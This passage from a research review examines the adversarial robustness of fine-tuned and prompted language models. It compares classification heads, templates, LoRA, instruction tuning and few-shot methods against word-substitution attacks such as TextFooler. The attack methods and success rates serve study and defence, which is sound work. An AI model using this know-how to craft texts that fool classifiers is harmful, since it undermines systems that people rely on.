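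To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They might change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier output "cat", then label it "cat". They trained a new classifier on thousands of these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the false labels at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

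A stricter version of the experiment makes it less likely that the changes also added a little of what a cat visibly looks like. The researchers replaced each class with one fixed other class, so that visible dog features always pointed to the same wrong answer. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on correctly labelled photographs.

This account also explains why an attack on one model often works on another. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn the same non-robust features, even if they share no weights. Shared features could cause some of the transfer that Qin and colleagues found along Hugging Face chains.

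Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so they are not necessarily meaningless patterns. The equivalent in a film review might be a single adjective, which is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion but easy to swap.

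### Two sources of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, so an attacker can push them across.

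The same split applies to the measures used on text. Boundary error equals clean accuracy multiplied by the attack success rate (ASR) if the attack finds every weakness. TextFooler does not, so for that attack this product is a lower bound. For BERT on short film reviews, the natural error was 14.0% and the boundary error was at least 74.5%. In Turbal and colleagues' study, the second stage of fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's natural error on gender bias but raised its boundary error by more.

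The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they cannot both be zero. They divide a line into stripes of width ε, labeled positive and negative in turn. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

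### Is the conflict built into real data?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real classes, unlike the stripes, do not touch each other. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and measure distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. Across three datasets, the gap was three to seven times the size of the attack, and in a fourth it was 36 times. These figures exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

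If every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so it is labeled correctly. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

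Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy in robust networks. Their adversarially trained network got 99.8% of CIFAR-10's training images right but only 83.5% of the test images. Under attack the gap was wider, at about 50 points, so much of the robustness the network had learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to improve its performance on new data. On SVHN, a set of images of digits, adding dropout to the training method that Zhang and colleagues had derived from their equation raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images and 1.5% under attack, so robust training still lowered clean accuracy, though by less than before.

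The reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that the classes in their task overlap. A weak feature can take any value under either label, so the data are not separated and the existence proof does not apply. This is correct, but measuring distances in a dataset cannot show whether the underlying classes overlap. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the 10,000-feature task above, any two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, because there are so many features. That is over 60 times the attacker's shift of 0.06. The sample would therefore appear well separated, even though no classifier for the task can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe finite datasets, not the distributions behind them.

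Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and on which a simple learning algorithm reaches 100% accuracy on clean test data. Yet any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. In every task, one fragile feature is enough to predict the label, so high accuracy on clean data is easy to reach. The robust features also determine the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task.

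The two sides disagree about how much accuracy a developer must give up to gain robustness, but neither claims that training for accuracy alone produces robustness. For fine-tuning, that agreement matters more than the dispute. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 93.8% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss function produces one that is only accurate.

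### From one distribution to a fine-tuned model

The theorems compare different classifiers on one distribution and do not follow a single model through training, so they are not enough to show that fine-tuning makes a model lose robustness it once had. The toy task can illustrate such a loss if we assume that pretraining has made the strong feature easy to use, so that the model begins near the top row of the table above. Training for accuracy then moves it down the table. A model that begins at the bottom has no robustness to lose. Experiments are needed to determine which starting point is closer to that of a pretrained language model. The random starting weights of a new classification head may also do damage.

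*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, which tracked image classifiers during training, also extends the Tsipras model to fine-tuning. Its pretrained classifier gives each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds 1/d more to k of them. By the paper's calculation, 99% accuracy requires η, the strength of these features, to be at least 2.33/√(k + d). Tuning more weights would therefore let a model reach that accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can reverse more easily.

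The calculation wrongly treats the added weight as new, independent evidence, when it only counts the same feature twice. If k = d, every weight doubles and so does the total score, so no prediction changes. The required η stays at 2.33/√d, but the formula gives 2.33/√(2d). The model also starts with no weight on the strong feature, so it has no robustness to lose. The paper presents this analysis as preliminary, and its experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the pretraining data, robustness stayed fairly stable during the last two points of accuracy gains. On harder tasks, such as telling 200 bird species apart, robustness dropped sharply over the last ten points of accuracy. That fits the idea that the final gains come from fragile features, though the paper did not identify the features themselves.

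### From pixels to words

An attacker in the toy task changes every part of the input slightly, whereas TextFooler replaces a few words. *SAFER* (2020) formalizes the second kind of attack by letting the attacker replace at most R words, each with a synonym from a fixed list. The distance between two texts is then the number of replaced words.

This difference weakens the argument from many weak clues. TextFooler changed about one word in six in the short film reviews. If an attacker could shift only one in six of the 10,000 weak features by 0.06, the average would fall from 0.03 to 0.02, and accuracy from 99.9% to 97.7%. The attack works in the toy task because it changes almost every feature. Swapping a single word could have a similarly broad effect inside a language model, since it alters many of the numbers that the network computes for the whole sentence, but the theorem does not establish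 this. Attacks on text may depend more on a few influential words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves, for two simple kinds of text classifier, that each further edit adds less to the attack's effect than the same edit would have added earlier. This helps explain why word-by-word searches like TextFooler's do well, but it is not evidence about whether greater accuracy reduces robustness.

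The separation argument carries over better, because its proof works for any measure of distance. If a careful reader would give a review the same label after every permitted edit, the reader's labels form a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so there need not be a trade-off. The argument fails when the synonym list allows "riveting" to become "baffling", since that swap can change the reader's label. It is also weaker for essay scoring, where neighbouring marks touch much as the stripes do. Word choice is part of what a marker assesses, so a few swaps may rightly move a borderline essay from one mark to the next. Other clues, such as essay length, can predict marks but be easy to manipulate, which makes them non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

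One result suggests that text classifiers need non-robust features less than the toy task implies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, trained models to filter out these features, using two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. Robust accuracy improved significantly and clean accuracy barely dropped, whereas giving up the weak features in the toy task lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points.

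### Theory closer to language models

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws a theoretical link between the robustness of a pretrained model's features and its robustness on a later task. The paper's method leaves the pretrained model almost unchanged and cleans the data before they reach it. The link suggests that a classifier built on frozen features can be robust if those features are. It does not show what happens when fine-tuning changes the features.

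Other papers study in-context learning, which is prompting with solved examples. They analyse linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, on numerical data. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker can force such a model to output any number by replacing one example in the prompt. The model behaves as if it took one step of a standard fitting procedure, which cannot discard outliers. The result holds at every point in the model's training, so the weakness does not develop late, as it would if fine-tuning caused it.

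*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) covers classification of slightly altered inputs. Ordinary pretraining cannot give the best possible robustness, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. Adversarial pretraining can, but it may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs however much data there is. In this simplified setting, the trade-off can arise without fine-tuning, and a prompted model is not a naturally robust baseline.

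## Experiments that vary how a model is fine-tuned

The theorems do not show whether a pretrained language model has any robustness to lose, or which part of fine-tuning would cause the loss. To study the second question, researchers fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same labelled examples in several ways, changing one step at a time. They have proposed four main causes: the random weights in a new classification head, the damage those weights do to pretrained features, a mismatch between the pretraining task and the new task, and forgetting what the model learned in pretraining.

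### A classification head or a blank to fill

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in two ways on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Their standard classifier had a classification head, while their template classifier kept the output layer that RoBERTa used in pretraining to predict hidden words. For the template classifier, the researchers added a template, such as "The answer is" followed by a blank, to each question and passage, and used the model's scores for "true" and "false" in the blank as its scores for the two labels. They averaged the scores from four templates.

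Clean accuracy was similar, at 80.6% for the standard classifier and 82.0% for the template classifier. The researchers then attacked both with TextFooler, allowing it to change at most 10% of the words. Accuracy fell to 28.2% for the standard classifier and 42.9% for the template classifier, which gives attack success rates (ASRs) of 65.0% and 47.7%.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.9% for the standard classifier and 51.5% for the template classifier. On short film reviews, the figures were 40.2% and 46.9%. Across these three datasets and four different attacks, templates raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 points. BERT and GPT-2 also benefited. However, GPT-2's clean accuracy on BoolQ rose too, from 61.0% to 72.5%, so its attack success rate fell only from 66.9% to 60.4%.

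Raman and colleagues trained both classifiers on samples of different sizes to rule out clean accuracy as the explanation for the RoBERTa result. When both had the same clean accuracy, the template classifier was still more robust. On AG News, it needed only about 5% of the training examples to match the robustness of a standard classifier trained on all of them.

Part of the gain on BoolQ comes from averaging over four templates. With a single template, accuracy under attack was between 35.9% and 38.5%, depending on the template. One template therefore accounts for 8 to 10 points of the improvement, and averaging adds another 4 to 7. Averaging probably helps because a swap that misleads the model with one template may not mislead it with the other three. The standard classifier was not averaged in this way. Averaging the scores of several standard classifiers, each with a different random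 head, would have made the comparison fairer.

### Removing parts of the head

RoBERTa's standard head has two layers. A dense layer multiplies the 768 numbers that summarise the text by a 768 × 768 matrix, and an output layer turns the result into one score per label. For two labels, the dense layer has 589,824 random weights and the output layer has 1,536. If random weights make the classifier easier to fool, it should become harder to fool when they are removed and easier to fool when more are added.

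Raman and colleagues tested this with four more classifiers. One has no dense layer. Another has no new weights because it reuses the pretrained word-predicting layer, but applies it to the summary of the text instead of a blank. For the other two, the researchers first trained an output layer on frozen RoBERTa features and then fine-tuned the whole model, once without a dense layer and once with a random one. The table shows results under TextFooler, with ASRs calculated from the paper's accuracies.

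| Version of RoBERTa | BoolQ, clean accuracy | BoolQ, accuracy under attack | BoolQ, ASR | AG News, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 80.6% | 28.2% | 65.0% | 42.9% |
| No dense layer | 81.3% | 37.4% | 54.0% | 46.7% |
| No new weights | 82.4% | 36.5% | 55.7% | 47.2% |
| Output layer trained first | 81.6% | 37.5% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| Output layer trained first, random dense layer added | 81.3% | 33.9% | 58.3% | 44.2% |
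| One template | 81.9% | 35.9% | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Four templates | 82.0% | 42.9% | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Four templates, meaningless answer words | 80.9% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 50.3% |

Removing the dense layer raised accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and about 4 on AG News. Removing every new weight had about the same effect, so the few random weights in the output layer seem to do little harm. The paper reports an average gain of about 8 points from each change, which matches the BoolQ results, but the average across both datasets and the two attacks in this test is closer to 6.

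Adding random weights also reduced robustness, as expected. When the researchers trained the output layer first, adding a random dense layer lowered it by 3.6 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on AG News. The introduction also mentions a sharp drop when random weights were added to the template classifier, but the paper gives no figures for that test.

It is harder to explain why the classifier with the added dense layer did 5.7 points better on BoolQ than the standard one (the paper's text says over 10), since their designs are nearly the same. Its output layer had learned to use RoBERTa's own features, but once fine-tuning began, the added dense layer, whose weights were random, scrambled those features before they reached it. The earlier training should have been of little use, so the number of random weights can't be the only thing that matters.

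BERT's results raise a similar doubt. BERT's head had no dense layer in this study, but templates still raised the model's accuracy under TextFooler by 9.3 points on BoolQ and 8.8 on AG News. Some of this gain probably came from averaging across templates, but the paper has no single-template result for BERT, so the size of that share is unknown.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* found that using a head raised the ASR mainly in small models. It fine-tuned Meta's OPT models to classify long film reviews, either with a head or by producing the word for the label. At 125 million weights, the ASR was 31.5% with a head and 23.0% without one, and at 350 million it was 27.4% and 19.2%. For the four models with 1.3 billion weights or more, the two ASRs differed by less than 1.5 points.

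The paper suggests that the attack caused the difference. The attack used the model's gradients to find the most damaging direction in which to change the text, which is easier when the model has a simple final layer. If so, a head makes a model easier to attack with this method, but not necessarily with others. This explanation does not work for Raman and colleagues' results, because TextFooler uses only the model's output scores.

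### Does the template match the pretraining task?

RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. A template classifier still answers by filling in a blank, while a standard classifier has to answer in a new way. Raman and colleagues argue that this mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning is a second cause of vulnerability, separate from the random weights.

To test whether the advantage of templates depends on pretraining, researchers trained both kinds of classifier from a RoBERTa network with random weights. The advantage disappeared. Accuracy under TextFooler was 14.8% for the standard classifier and 11.7% for the template classifier on BoolQ, and 13.4% and 12.2% on AG News. Templates therefore help only if the model has been pretrained.

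This result fits the mismatch explanation, but it fits the random-weight explanation equally well, because a random head cannot damage pretrained features in a network that has none. The researchers point out that their result does not contradict the random-weight explanation. It therefore can't show that mismatch has an effect of its own. It does show that pretraining makes a standard classifier more robust, lowering the ASR on BoolQ from 77.9% to 65.0%.

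Raman and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the answer words matters. Accuracy under attack fell only from 42.9% to 42.1% when they replaced "true" and "false" with "jack" and "john", and to 41.2% when they used empty slots in the vocabulary. The wording of the template made little difference either. A template with a blank after "Ruby emerald" gave 36.8%, within the range of the sensible templates. With enough fine-tuning, the model can learn to connect any word with any label.

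Even with meaningless answers, the template classifier was more robust than the classifier without a dense layer, by 42.1% to 37.4%, and the researchers attribute this gap to the match with pretraining. But the 42.1% is an average over four templates. On BoolQ, single templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, about the same as the classifier without a dense layer. On AG News, the single template they tested was 1.9 points ahead, not much more than the variation between training runs. On this evidence, most of the benefit of templates comes from avoiding the randomly initialized dense layer and from averaging, and filling a blank may add little by itself.

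### Checking the altered texts with human readers

To check whether TextFooler's swaps had changed the right answers, Raman and colleagues gave 250 BoolQ examples to graduate students in machine learning. TextFooler had altered 167 of them to fool an adversarially trained template classifier, and the other 83 were originals. The students suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals. Their average confidence in their answers was 75% on altered texts and 90% on originals.

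For 47% of the altered texts, the student suspected tampering or gave an answer that differed from the original label. The researchers conclude that the template classifier is more robust than its scores suggest. The 47% probably overstates the problem, because the students also made mistakes on 15% of the originals, and that figure could be as high as 21% if suspected tampering is counted too. The students saw no texts altered to fool the standard classifier, so the study can't show whether invalid swaps distort the comparison between the two classifiers.

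### How a random head could distort pretrained features

Random weights could make the head itself fragile, or they could damage the pretrained weights before it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes the second explanation and calls it feature distortion.

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in the direction that most reduces the model's error. The pretrained weights affect the error only through the head, so the head's weights determine the direction in which the pretrained weights change. The head's weights start out random, so the earliest updates change the pretrained features to suit random weights.

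A small example shows the damage. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced the feature f = x₁ + x₂. The ideal head would multiply f by 1, but the random head multiplies it by 0.1. Every training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the model outputs 0.1 when it should output 1. Training in small steps corrects this by raising both the head's weight, to about 0.79, and the feature's weight on x₁, to about 1.27, so that their product is 1. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in training and doesn't affect the error.

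The model now gets every training example right. But for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because fine-tuning has stretched the feature in only one direction. If the developer freezes the feature and trains the head first, the head's weight reaches 1 and the error disappears. Fine-tuning the whole model afterwards doesn't change the feature, because no error remains.

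Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that when test data vary in directions the training data do not cover, fine-tuning the whole model does worse than training only the head, if the pretrained features are good. On data similar to the training data, fine-tuning usually does better because it can adapt the features to the task. In their experiments, training the head first and then the whole model improved accuracy on both kinds of data.

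Their experiments used images and shifted data, which differ from the training data but were not designed to fool the model. An attack on text searches for the changes that do the most harm. Unusual synonyms may well produce texts that the training data do not cover, so distortion could plausibly help an attacker, but the theory doesn't establish this.

Raman and colleagues ran the closest test on text by training a classifier's output layer before the rest of the model. On BoolQ, this classifier was 9.3 points more accurate under attack than the standard one, as the distortion theory predicts. But it also lacked the standard classifier's dense layer, and removing that layer without training the output layer first worked just as well. The researchers did not measure how much the pretrained features changed in any version, so the results do not show that distortion caused the difference.

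They also tested RoBERTa on shifted text. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets, then tested it on all five. Average accuracy across all pairs of training and test datasets was 87.6% with the standard head, 88.3% when they trained the output layer first, and 89.7% with templates. Training the output layer first raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, much less than it did on BoolQ under attack.

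### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that a model trained for a long time on one task keeps forgetting general features of language that would have helped it resist attacks. They studied this mainly in adversarial training, where they expected more forgetting than in ordinary fine-tuning.

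The researchers expected adversarial training to move a model further from its pretrained state than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the model has to learn to handle texts altered to fool it, which are unlike ordinary text. Adversarial training also usually takes several times as long, which gives the weights more time to drift. The measured distance between the pretrained and current weights kept growing during training, and it was larger when the researchers put more emphasis on robustness relative to accuracy on unaltered text.

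This drift alone can't explain why fine-tuned models are easy to fool, because the models trained to be more robust drifted further. Dong and colleagues make the narrower claim that adversarial training would work better if the model kept more of what it had learned in pretraining. They also tried two existing methods that keep the weights close to their pretrained values, but neither consistently improved robustness.

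Their own method preserves information in the model's features and lets the weights move. Let Y be the label, S the features from the model in training, and T the features that a frozen copy of the pretrained model produces for the same text. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The method maximises

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

The first term on the right rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that preserve the pretrained model's information about how texts with the same label differ. For example, one positive review might praise the acting and another the photography. A sentiment classifier could give both reviews identical features and still label them correctly, but the second term penalises it for losing that difference.

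In practice, the researchers take a batch of N texts with the same label. They alter text i to fool the current model, which turns it into features sᵢ, while the frozen copy turns each unaltered text j into features tⱼ. A scoring function f measures how well two sets of features match, and training lowers the loss

−log [exp f(sᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, tⱼ)]

The loss is near 0 when the features of the altered text clearly match those of its own original, and log N when they match all the originals equally well. The method compares only texts with the same label because it would otherwise also reward spreading the features over both classes, which makes the classes harder to separate. Without this restriction, accuracy under attack was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower.

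They tested BERT and RoBERTa on long film reviews and on SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another. They used two word-swapping attacks, PWWS and one based on a genetic algorithm. Adding the information term to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all eight combinations of model, dataset and attack, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. The largest gain was for RoBERTa on film reviews under the genetic attack, from 70.3% to 73.5%. Accuracy in the same test was 42.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, so adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement and the information term for a small part.

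The method doesn't always make correct answers harder to flip. For RoBERTa on film reviews, clean accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.2%, while the ASR under the genetic attack stayed at about 12% to 13%. For BERT, the paper gives two clean accuracies for ordinary adversarial training, 74.6% and 78.1%. The lower one is slightly below the 74.8% measured under attack, so 78.1% is more plausible. If that figure is right, the new term hardly changed BERT's clean accuracy and reduced its ASR from about 4% to 1%.

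There is less evidence on ordinary fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues say it causes less forgetting than adversarial training, and adding their information term to it raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on film reviews by only about 0.3 points. They report no attacks on that model. Forgetting may therefore limit adversarial training but not be a major reason why ordinary fine-tuned models are easy to fool.

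### Does freezing the original weights help?

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, so it might seem to protect the model from both distortion and forgetting. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on long film reviews and found almost no difference in ASR:

| Model | ASR without LoRA | ASR with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million weights | 83.5% | 83.1% |
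| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 16.5% | 16.8% |

This doesn't rule out distortion or forgetting, because even with the original weights frozen, LoRA's added matrices can still change the output of every layer they are added to. The comparison covers only one dataset and one kind of attack. Within those limits, it suggests that a developer who uses LoRA to save memory has no reason to expect a more fragile or more robust classifier.

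### Instruction tuning before the final task

The same study compared T5, a Google model, with Flan-T5, a version that Google trained further to follow instructions on more than a thousand tasks. The researchers fine-tuned both on long film reviews. Flan-T5's training resembles the two-stage training in Turbal and colleagues' study, except that its first stage covered many more tasks.

| Weights | T5, ASR | Flan-T5, ASR |
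|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| 220 million | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| 770 million | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| 3 billion | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| 11 billion | 47.5% | 66.0% |

Flan-T5 was easier to fool than T5 at four of the five sizes. The exception, at 220 million weights, may be due to a poor training run for T5, whose clean accuracy at that size was only 80.1%, compared with 84.8% at 60 million weights.

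The largest gap, between the two models with 11 billion weights, is unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, T5 at that size has the same figures as Flan-T5 has in this comparison, so at least one of the two entries is probably a mistake. Excluding that pair, instruction tuning raised the ASR by 4 to 11 points at three sizes and lowered it by 6 points at one.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the attack could more easily find the words that most influenced Flan-T5 because the model had already seen data similar to the film reviews and understood the task better. The study did not test this explanation. Testing a version of Flan-T5 that had never seen sentiment data would show whether the similarity matters or whether any large amount of extra training has the same effect.

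### Seven ways to fine-tune an image classifier

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, the study that tracked image classifiers during training, compares more tuning methods than any of the text experiments. It started from one pretrained image model and attacked it on five datasets, and used a sixth only to test the model on shifted data. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, about an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

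The seven methods differ in which weights they train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, and linear probing trains only the head. The other five train at most 4% of the weights. BitFit adjusts only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA adds its thin matrices, Adapter and Compacter insert small new layers, and (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the model's internal signals.

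Robustness rose early and fell later with every method, but by different amounts. To compare the methods, the researchers plotted a curve through the points in each run that no other point beat on both accuracy and robustness. They then calculated the area under the curve, which would be 1 for a perfect method.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ |
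|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Birds | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit looks like the safer choice for both simple and complex tasks, although the paper recommends Compacter for the complex ones. BitFit scored within 0.01 of Compacter on the three complex datasets and more than twice as high on CIFAR-10. LoRA scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, and it had no advantage in the language-model comparison.

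Linear probing is the most informative case because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. It had the lowest score on three datasets and one of the lower scores on the other two, but it should have done well if distorted features were the main reason for vulnerability. Its lower accuracy partly explains the low scores, because lower accuracy also reduces the area. Even so, the result suggests that this model's pretrained features were not very robust.

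Linear probing also did worst on shifted data, with an average accuracy of 61%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite under large shifts. Their theorem assumes good pretrained features, so both results can be right if this model's features suited the shifted images less well. In that case, freezing the features protects a classifier only if they already suit the task.

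### How directly researchers have tested each cause

The table ranks the proposed causes by how directly researchers have tested them with attacks on text, from most to least direct. A higher rank does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

| Proposed cause | Most direct test on text | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the head | Removing or adding a dense layer in RoBERTa | Full set of versions tested on one model and two datasets |
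| Earlier training on other tasks | T5 against Flan-T5 | One dataset, one reversal and one doubtful pair |
| Mismatch with the pretraining task | Templates with and without pretraining | Random weights predict the same result |
| Distorted features | Training the output layer first | No measurement of the features, and no dense layer |
| Forgetting | Adding an information term to adversarial training | No attack results for ordinary fine-tuning |

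The random initial weights in a classifier's head may make it easier to fool directly, or they may do so by distorting the pretrained features during fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could attack RoBERTa classifiers with and without a dense layer in the head, and measure how far each one's features have moved from their pretrained values. If the features move equally far but the classifier with the dense layer is still easier to fool, the weakness is probably in the head itself.

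## Fine-tuned and prompted models compared

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned every classifier they tested, so a developer cannot use their results to choose between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. For a fair comparison, researchers would test one model, say an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on the same reviews, first with instructions alone and then after fine-tuning. They would generate new attacks against each version and compare the attack success rates (ASRs).

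Each of the available studies covers only part of this comparison. *Decomposed Trust* came closest, finding that fine-tuning often made LLaMA-2 models more sensitive to attack, but the study of code generation found the opposite. The classification studies either compare several ways of fine-tuning one model or attack prompted models without also testing a fine-tuned version.

### Training on a few examples or on thousands

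Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, kept the pretrained model the same throughout. They used ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT with 235 million weights, on six tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One version had a classification head and trained on all the labelled data. The others trained on only 64 examples per class. Of these, one also had a head, and three filled in a blank, as Raman and colleagues' template classifiers did:

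- LM-BFF adds solved examples to each input.
- PET combines models trained with four different prompts.
- iPET has earlier models label extra texts, which later models then train on.

The last three all change the model's weights, although researchers call them "prompt-based". The study therefore compares kinds of fine-tuning and includes no untuned model.

The test texts came from AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of adversarial inputs that human readers had checked. Nookala and colleagues measured the relative drop in accuracy:

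relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy on AdvGLUE) / clean accuracy

This resembles an ASR, but it compares averages on two test sets and does not follow individual texts.

| Method | Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | All | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Classification head | 64 per class | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
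| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 64 per class | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that basic prompt-based learning (LM-BFF) is less robust than full fine-tuning, but that prompt-based methods using several prompts or extra unlabelled text are more robust than full fine-tuning. They base the first conclusion on an average gap of 1.6 points. They also write that LM-BFF did worse on four of the six tasks, but their table of accuracy drops shows three.

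The relative drop also makes weak classifiers look more robust than they are, because one that guesses at random has no accuracy above chance to lose. If guessing gets half the answers right on the four two-label tasks and a third on the two three-label tasks, it averages 44.4%. Full fine-tuning then loses 69% of its accuracy above guessing, and the head trained on few examples loses 70%, so the head's apparent advantage disappears. LM-BFF loses 81%, which shows its lower robustness more clearly than the paper's own figures do. PET and iPET each lose a little over 62%.

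Full fine-tuning still got more adversarial texts right than any other method, so this evidence gives a developer with plenty of labelled data no reason to train on less of it.

The paper also tested LM-BFF with different numbers of examples on two tasks. On sentiment, the relative drop in accuracy shrank from 39% with 16 examples per class to 33% with 256. On the sentence-pair task, the paper's accuracies imply that the drop grew from 29% to 36%, although the paper reports that it shrank slightly on both tasks. Clean accuracy on the sentence-pair task rose by 14 points and accuracy on the adversarial texts by only 4.5, so the model classified more adversarial texts correctly but lost a larger share of its accuracy to them.

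### Attacks on prompted classifiers

Attacks published in 2025 show that prompted classifiers can be easy to fool. These classifiers haven't been trained on the task's labelled examples, so such training can't be the cause of their weakness.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested two models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its attack replaced at most five words per text with near-synonyms. TextFooler uses a model's confidence scores, but many commercial models return only words, so this attack relied on the model's own statements of how confident it was.

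That study included no fine-tuned models, but *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the same tasks. The table shows both sets of results.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Llama-3-8B, prompted | 90.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| | Mistral-7B, prompted | 87.9% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
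| | Llama-7B, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 15.3% | 82.0% |
| News topics | Llama-3-8B, prompted | 61.6% | 30.7% | 43.1% |
| | Mistral-7B, prompted | 66.0% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| | Llama-7B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 21.6% | 73.2% |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate and harder to fool on both tasks, even though its attacker could inspect its weights. This goes against the claim that fine-tuning makes models easier to fool, but the comparison depends on which attack is used on the prompted model. Formento and colleagues also tried three older attacks on the prompted Llama, which succeeded 2.2%, 8.4% and 9.7% of the time on sentiment. If the table used any of those figures, the prompted model would look more robust.

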